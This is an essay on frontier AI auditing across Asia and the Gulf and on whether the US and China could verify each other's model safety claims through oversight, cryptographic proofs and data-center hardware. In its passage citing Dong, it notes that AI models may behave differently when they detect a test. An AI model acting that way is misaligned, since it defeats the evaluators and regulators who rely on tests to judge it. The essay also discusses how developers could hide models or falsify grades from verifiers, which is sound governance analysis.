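In the Gulf, the state often owns the AI developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. G42, whose shareholders include the sovereign fund Mubadala, builds data centers and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. In January 2024 Abu Dhabi created a council to direct its AI policy, with Tahnoon as chairman and G42's chief executive as a member.

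Saudi Arabia has a similar overlap. The Saudi Data and AI Authority wrote the country's AI ethics principles and oversees its data protection law, and it also developed the ALLaM language model. In 2025 that model passed to Humain, a new company owned by the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and Humain, and the data authority reports to him as prime minister.

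Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE had a general law on frontier AI safety in 2025. If either passed one, a local auditor who criticized the developer would be criticizing the people who could amend the law. Chinese officials can at least gain from exposing a private company such as Evergrande, but a Saudi official who exposed Humain would be exposing the crown prince's project. Ownership therefore makes it harder for auditors to be independent in these two countries than it usually is in China, where the leading developers are mostly private.

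Foreign suppliers can exert some outside pressure. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of G42 and Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Washington mainly wanted to stop the chips or their computing power from reaching China, so the conditions don't require anyone to test whether Falcon is safe. But they give an outsider some access that no local law provides, and the buyers accepted them because they had no comparable alternative. Many Falcon models also have public weights, so outsiders can download and test them.

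### Where each country is weakest

The last column of the table is a judgment about which of the five conditions would stop a frontier audit first.

| Country | Main developers | What the law required in late 2026 | Who may assess | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | NTT, Sakana AI, Preferred Networks, SB Intuitions | Cooperation with government policy, without penalties; a bill would add duties and fines | AI Safety Institute, with few staff and no power over developers | Access |
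| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage | Risk management and reports to the ministry, for models above 10²⁶ operations that pose a systemic risk | Science ministry and AI safety institute | Consequences |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | No general AI law; voluntary testing | Private testers matched with users by IMDA and its foundation | Access to foreign developers |
| India | Sarvam AI, BharatGen | No separate AI law; existing laws and voluntary guidelines | AI Safety Institute; regulators of particular sectors | An independent auditor, because few are qualified |
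| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | No general frontier AI law as of 2025 | Government bodies; US officials for chip conditions | Independence from the state as owner |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | No general frontier AI law as of 2025 | Saudi Data and AI Authority; US officials for chip conditions | Independence from the state as owner |

The agreed standard is missing everywhere, including in the West, so it doesn't separate these countries from each other.

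Japan has competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, but its officials could not get some AI companies to answer questions. China's CAC can demand test accounts and documents before a chatbot opens to the public. Access depends on whether lawmakers have given somebody the power to demand it, which democracy doesn't guarantee. Japan's advantage is that it has independent institutions and an audience for audit findings outside the government. If a Japanese ministry suppressed a critical report about SoftBank, opposition politicians and newspapers could publicly challenge the ministry.

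Political systems matter most for the conditions that are slowest to change. Japan's parliament could fix much of the country's access problem in one session, and South Korea's could multiply its fines. India would need several years to train enough testers. The UAE's rulers control both the developer and its overseer, and would have to give up control of one to fix the problem. China has some of the legal powers that Japan and South Korea lack, but it has the same difficulty as the Gulf states when a finding would embarrass the leadership.

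In all six countries, the ministries or agencies that fund and promote AI often also check its safety. Western governments do this too. In the US, for example, CAISI belongs to a department whose job is to help American business. This overlap is a weakness, but it can't explain why auditing would work in the West and fail elsewhere.

### What happens to borrowed law

Most countries that adopt AI auditing will borrow the rules from abroad, as many did with their civil codes and company law. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor studied the results of earlier legal borrowing.

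They compared 49 countries. To measure how well each legal system worked, they combined ratings of its courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. They then separated countries that had developed their own law from those that had imported it. Among the importers, they distinguished countries that had adapted the foreign law or already knew its basic principles from the rest.

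How a country received its law predicted the quality of its legal institutions better than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. Countries that had adapted the law, or whose people were familiar with it, had better legal institutions. The way the law arrived also affected economic development indirectly, through the quality of these institutions. The legal tradition itself had a weaker effect, which varied with the measure used.

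The proposed explanation is that law works only if people use it and lawyers and officials keep developing it, which they are less likely to do when the rules don't fit their needs. Japan is a good example of adaptation. Its government had a French jurist help draft a civil code in the 1880s, postponed the code after fierce criticism from Japanese lawyers, and replaced it in 1898 with one that drew heavily on German law.

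This suggests that for audit rules, fitting the institutions people already use matters more than copying California or Brussels. South Korea could extend its system of assigned auditors, and India could add AI tests to the work of its data auditors and banking regulator. In China, a frontier audit modeled on the existing personal-information audits would probably work better than a translation of the four assurance levels, because companies and officials already know the procedure. The same finding suggests that the American conditions on the Gulf's chips will last only as long as Washington enforces them, since nobody in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh had a reason of their own to adopt them.

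The 2003 study is only a loose guide to AI auditing. It concerned whole legal systems, many of them introduced under colonial rule, while an audit rule is a narrow technical requirement for a few companies. Those companies' foreign customers and investors may also demand an audit even if local officials are indifferent. The study's sample of 49 countries is small for separating the effects of borrowed law from those of everything else in the countries' histories.

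The largest difference is that no country yet has a tested system of frontier AI auditing to borrow, whereas France and Germany had working civil codes when Japan's lawyers studied them. Countries that borrow now would be adopting a first version, which will contain mistakes. This makes adaptation more important, because a country that copies the rules word for word may not notice when the country that wrote them makes corrections.

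### Who writes the standards

People also resist borrowed rules that they had no say in. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body, counted seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Every G7 country belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

Formal membership doesn't guarantee equal influence either. Each participating country in the international standards body ISO has one vote on AI standards, but the experts who can write drafts and attend years of meetings usually work for large companies or well-funded institutes. A small country can vote against a paragraph but may not have the staff to propose a better one. The American national standards body runs the secretariat of the main AI committee.

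Some of the countries compared here have much less to complain about than others. While chairing the G7 in 2023, Japan began the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for advanced AI, and 56 countries and regions now take part in its wider group. Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to the network of AI safety institutes that ran the multilingual tests. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, Singapore's IMDA has also matched its own principles to American and ISO frameworks, so a company can reuse some of the work it did for one framework to meet another. Indonesia and Nigeria have a stronger complaint, because their people use the models but their governments have little part in testing them.

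Frontier AI rules arguably don't have to be universal. Perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier models, nearly all in the United States and China. A standard for reading their training logs mainly concerns those companies, their auditors and the governments that can punish them. If 190 countries had to agree on the standard, several generations of models would be out of date before they did.

Companies like this argument because it saves them work. At a hearing in November 2026, Anthropic asked Japan's working group for a system in which one model evaluation and one report would count in every country, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic also supported binding rules and government supervision. Google opposed duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions wanted the rules to cover foreign providers so that Japanese companies would not carry the burden alone.

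A single evaluation makes sense for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether thieves could copy the model's weights from the developer's computers, but less sense for how the model treats a caste name in Tamil or a request about a local power grid. People in California may not know that these local questions matter, as Singapore's red-teaming exercise showed with regional stereotypes. A few governments could therefore write the rules on evidence and auditor independence, while others add tests for their own languages and infrastructure.

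Countries without frontier developers can also set terms as customers. Japan's bill would use the size of the Japanese market to demand information from companies based abroad. India is one of the largest markets for American chatbots and could do the same, though it has so far chosen not to. Nepal lacks this leverage because a developer would lose little by leaving. Its regulators would have to rely on audits that others had ordered, so they would gain more from the right to read the full reports than from one vote on an ISO committee.

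## Whether rival states could believe each other's audits

A country like Nepal may accept foreign AI audits because it has no better source of information. But the American and Chinese governments have their own testers and intelligence agencies, and each expects the other to put national interest ahead of candor. Each could therefore give very little weight to an audit that satisfies the other's regulators.

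An audit that satisfies a domestic regulator may not convince a rival government, partly because the rival can do less about a doubtful report. The regulator can call the auditor back, demand missing papers and punish lies, but a rival government can rarely do any of this. The rival also has to consider that the company's own government may have helped it cheat, whereas the regulator usually worries only about the company.

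Take the claim that a developer tested a model for weapons misuse before releasing it. A domestic regulator might accept a signed report with the test logs attached. A rival would want to know more:

- Is the released model the one that the auditor tested?
- Did the testers try as hard as a real attacker would?
- Did managers have the results before they approved the release?
- Does the developer have another powerful model that nobody tested?

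Documents cannot rule out a hidden model, because a developer with one would produce the same paperwork as a developer without one.

### Why each side discounts the other's auditors

A favorable report is persuasive only if the auditor would probably have written something else had the claim been false. Suppose Washington sees an even chance that a Chinese developer tested its model properly, and expects the auditor to confirm the claim 95 percent of the time if it is true. If Washington thinks the auditor would also confirm a false claim 10 percent of the time, a favorable report raises its confidence from 50 percent to

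0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90 percent.

If it thinks the auditor would confirm a false claim 80 percent of the time, because officials want the model to succeed, the same report raises its confidence only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent.

The auditor may be honest in both cases, but the US government is reacting to its own guess about political pressure, and the auditor can do little to change that guess.

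Dong Ting, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the distrust on both sides in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Officials in Beijing see an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Officials in Washington are little reassured by even a sincere safety pledge if no outsider has verified it. Both sides have some evidence for their distrust. CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations when the government ordered it to, and no Chinese auditor is known to have stayed in business after defying the leadership.

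A rival state's audit is easier to believe when it reports a danger than when it reports that a model is safe. If a state-backed Chinese institute announced that a leading Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen, the US government would have little reason to suspect the institute of favoring the developer. It might suspect a bluff meant to frighten Americans into slowing down, but such a bluff would also damage the reputation of a Chinese product. Rival governments could therefore probably exchange warnings about dangerous models long before they could accept each other's safety certificates.

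### Why a request for access can look like spying

The evidence that would convince a rival is often what a government most wants to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. In the weapons example, the test questions may reveal what a government's experts know about pathogens, and the model's answers may contain usable instructions. A rival given the trained parameters could run its own copy of the model. American officials could learn from computing records how many restricted chips a Chinese developer had obtained.

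An auditor would ask for the same things as a spy. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe talks held in September amid accusations of AI theft. Weapons inspection also provides a bad precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. A Chinese official who remembers this has reason to be wary of an American auditor, even a sincere one.

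According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. A useful inspection therefore requires the host to let a rival bring equipment into its data center, and that equipment might record more than the two sides agreed to.

If the host refuses to admit inspectors, the rival learns little, because a state with ordinary secrets to protect would keep them out just as a state that had broken an agreement would.

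### Three ways to check one claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad safety goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. The paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, was published on November 24, 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international cooperation on AI safety. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

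Broadly, the evidence comes from people and documents, from mathematics, or from equipment in data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the subject into six layers of verification, but assesses many of the same methods. The table applies the three approaches to the weapons example.

| Approach | Example claim | What someone checks | What a rival must still trust | Maturity |
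|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Staff tested this model for weapons misuse, and managers saw the results before release | Test logs, launch approvals and staff accounts | That the files are complete and the staff are truthful | Usable now, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Proof-based | The model with this digital fingerprint scored below the agreed danger limit | A proof or signed record that the agreed test gave this result | That the test measures the danger, and that the proof system is secure | Available at limited scale for less sensitive work |
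| Infrastructure-based | The developer released the model it tested, and ran no other large model in secret | Records of which models ran on which chips, and when | The makers of the chips and sensors, and the search for hidden data centers | Mostly still in development |

Oversight is the quickest approach to start using because it needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs relatively simple, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. This makes oversight less suitable for checking the weapons claim than for finding a hidden data center, which hundreds of people might have to keep quiet about. Perhaps only a test leader and a manager would know that a score had been falsified.

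Britain has tried something similar with a Chinese company. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury where security-cleared British staff, paid by Huawei, examined its telecoms equipment and source code. A board led by a British intelligence official supervised the work from 2014. The staff found serious flaws and struggled to confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. But the British cybersecurity agency did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the flaws.

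Britain nonetheless decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions had made the company's future equipment harder to vouch for. The center shows that a foreign government can inspect a Chinese company's confidential technology for years and learn a lot. But Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to sell to British phone companies, and it lost those sales anyway.

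### How a proof would work

Lawfare explains the basic idea of proof-based verification. One party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other party can confirm that the result is correct without seeing the data. For the weapons claim, the two governments could proceed like this:

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives it to both governments.
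2. The governments agree on a test program and a limit for dangerous answers.
3. The developer runs the program on chips that keep the model and its answers encrypted. The chips sign a record of the program, the model's fingerprint and the score.
4. The rival government checks the signature and reads the score. It doesn't receive the parameters or the answers.
5. After release, the rival compares the fingerprints of the tested and released models.

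Anyone can do the final comparison if the developer publishes the model's weights. For a closed model that runs on the developer's own computers, someone also has to show that the online service uses the tested file.

The encrypted processing in step 3 is called confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says features of recent Nvidia chips already make it possible at a limited scale for less sensitive work. Governments would need to invest heavily in data center security before they could rely on it for their most sensitive models. A purely mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the chip, but it requires much more computation.

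Some weapons tests are also hard to automate. Testers may watch volunteers try to complete a laboratory task, or may need a biologist to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and no proof can confirm that the biologist judged well.

The governments could deal with part of this problem by checking a sample, though this would catch widespread cheating much more reliably than a single false grade. Suppose the developer fingerprints a file of 2,000 graded answers, and a joint panel then picks 60 at random to grade again. If the developer had falsified 100 of the grades, the panel would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it had falsified only the grade of the most dangerous answer, the chance would be 3 percent.

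### What the equipment could show

Infrastructure-based methods are meant to show what a developer's computers have been doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. A verifier could use a data center's power use to estimate how much computing it had done, then compare that estimate with what the developer had declared. A large gap might mean that the developer had trained a model it had not declared.

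Baker and colleagues thought some of the external devices could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. They warned in 2025 that developers could probably get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially. The Oxford researchers thought governments could verify rules for AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

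All of this equipment is useless in a data center that the rival doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on one analysis that suggests it is possible to detect hidden facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the facility used them at 40 percent efficiency for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it could do about

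10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a third of the computation that brings a model under South Korea's safety duties. A slightly smaller facility could therefore do a lot of training, and nobody has established how small a facility must be to escape detection.

### Can technical proof stand in for political trust?

Dong thinks rival states could believe each other's audits to some extent. Dong argues that cooperation should come before trust, although people often suggest the reverse. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong similarly wants AI researchers to build "the technical machinery that diminishes" the need for trust, with repeatable tests by third parties and records that reveal tampering.

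This is a more modest hope than replacing trust completely. Dong calls it naive to think verification can take politics out of technology, and expects disputes over red lines and where test data comes from. AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so Dong wants both sides to design continuous checks rather than rely on a single certificate.

The argument is sound for narrow facts. If an American official can calculate a model's fingerprint, he doesn't need to rely on a Chinese official's opinion of its developer. But governments still have to make political decisions about what to prove, who makes the equipment and what to do about a violation.

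Whoever chooses the claim to be audited also decides which dangers the audit covers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanging methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the US had defined alone. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* quotes these remarks from May 2026. Washington would similarly reject tests written only in Beijing. Even if both sides agreed on a weapons test and had perfect proof that a model passed it, the result would show almost nothing about the danger if the test was easy. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that achieve their purpose as a separate problem, which verification doesn't solve.

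Rival states already suspect each other's hardware. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20 chip it sold in China, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking features for advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would be just as suspicious of a verification feature built into an American chip, and the United States would be unlikely to trust monitoring equipment made by Huawei.

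Both sides might accept simple devices that they had designed together. Each government could take apart a random sample of the finished devices and let the rest go into data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The method produces raw evidence, which somebody would still have to analyze to show that the developer had followed a rule.

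Neither side has an authority above it that could act on a breach. *How to Catch a GPU* covers how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one. It also leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each government would probably enforce such a pact by threatening to drop its own restraint. That threat can deter a large and obvious violation, but it is much less suitable when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a power reading that could mean either secret training or a faulty sensor.

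The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on a series of steps before either side is under suspicion. For example, the accused side might have to explain an odd reading within a week, then allow a second measurement, and lose some agreed benefit only if it refused.

### Where the talks stand

The two governments have so far discussed dialogue and warnings much more than verification. They held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, which led later that year to an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, they did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

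When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue. Asia Society noted at the time that Washington had not issued a parallel statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details, so the two sides may have started with different ideas of what the talks were about.

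Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams discussed AI during consultations on trade and the economy. Including AI in these consultations gives it regular attention from senior officials, but may also tempt them to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips.

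Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, they agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the terms included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

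The subject closest to auditing came up on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would cover methods and would not give either side a right to see the other's results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed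 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on managing AI safety, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and an agreement this important needs confirmation from a more reliable source. The article also reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the summit. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that big disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved.

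The alert channel is the most useful result for auditing, because a state can more easily believe a rival's bad news than its good news. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, silence could mean that no incident occurred, that officials did not consider an incident serious, or that they hid one.

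Unofficial talks have gone on longer. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to the center's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Each side has also published three studies of AI terms. These studies may have done more practical good than a more ambitious declaration, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

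### Five ways to cooperate

The options below differ mainly in how much each government would have to reveal and how far it would have to trust the other's people.

| Option | How it would handle the weapons claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Both sides publish or exchange ways of testing for weapons misuse | Neither learns whether the other used them |
| Parallel testing | Each side runs an agreed test at home and exchanges the results | A government can misreport results for a secret model |
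| Mutual recognition | Each accepts the other's audit report | It needs common standards and confidence in the other's supervisors |
| Joint teams | Testers from both countries examine the model together | The host must admit a rival's staff to a sensitive site |
| Neutral host | A third country runs the test | Both sides must trust the host with secrets |

Parallel testing looks like the best place to start. American and Chinese institutes could each test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, and compare scores. Both institutes already have access to the files, so neither side could hide a bad model or learn a trade secret. If an American team got dangerous help from a model in 30 percent of attempts and a Chinese team in 4 percent, they could check whether their methods explained the gap before anyone accused a developer of lying. Similar scores would show that the other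 side's testers were competent, but not that they would report honestly on a secret model.

Several Chinese experts have proposed steps of about this size. In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and suggested joint or parallel exercises and technical exchanges on evaluation. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

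Mutual recognition of audits is hard even between friendly governments. The United States and the European Union now rely on many of each other's inspections of medicine factories, but a 1998 attempt stalled, and American officials did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all EU member countries until 2019. Those officials could assess the inspectorates against shared manufacturing standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent shared standards.

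The Common Criteria, an arrangement for certifying computer security products, is even closer to the AI case. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and India, recognize each other's certificates under it. Since 2014 it has generally covered only the lower levels of scrutiny, and China is not a member. If allies hesitate to accept each other's most thorough checks on a firewall, the United States and China won't soon accept each other's AAL-3 audits.

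In 1988 American scientists used their own equipment to measure a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such explosions but had disagreed about how to measure them. They brought the treaty into force in 1990. A joint AI audit could begin with an older model that neither side considered secret, so that a failure would do little harm.

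The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities in China alongside Chinese regulators, and *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a precedent for AI. The arrangement shows that inspection can work even when local regulators are not politically independent. However, as a nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and AI auditors would most want to see the models it chose not to offer.

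Holding audits in a neutral country would reduce the need to send inspectors to a rival's territory. Singapore has experience testing AI, though its sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The larger obstacle is that both governments might have to let a secret model leave the country. Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. A cluster in Singapore could hold the test equipment, while each model stayed in its own country and answered test questions over a secure connection. This would protect the models' parameters, but the host could not be sure which model was answering.

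Even two American companies have found it difficult to arrange mutual testing. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Those companies share a legal system and wouldn't have had to reveal an unreleased model.

### The case against cooperating

Skeptics worry that cooperation on testing will help a rival build more powerful AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, which can also be used to train a model to carry them out better. Research into a model's inner workings can help auditors, but it has also inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to chips.

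The worry is reasonable for Americans in particular. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States but newer in China, so China might learn more from an exchange at first. Anthropic has argued, in a paper about AI leadership rather than audits, that America and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

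But the risk depends heavily on what the two sides share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work could advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol can leave out the test questions and still specify that testers should remove a model's refusals, repeat each question 100 times and ask two biologists to grade the answers.

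The United States also gains if Chinese testing improves. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington can have a security interest in cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its own development. Open weights strengthen this argument, because if a Chinese developer misses a dangerous ability and publishes the model, people in the United States can download it the same day.

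Another objection is that cooperation could make weak oversight look respectable. If a Chinese developer's model passed one narrow joint test, the developer might advertise the model as approved by the Americans, and officials could cite the test as proof that China needed no independent auditors. An American company could use the same test to argue against regulation at home. Readers might also trust a certificate with two governments' names on it more than the testing justified.

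This is a convincing objection to mutual recognition, because a government that accepts a foreign audit report vouches for the auditing system that produced it. Parallel testing doesn't require that endorsement. The two governments could publish what they tested, what they were not allowed to see and when the result expires, and forbid developers to describe the result as an approval. If a developer broke that rule, either government could say so without revealing a secret or asking for the other's permission.
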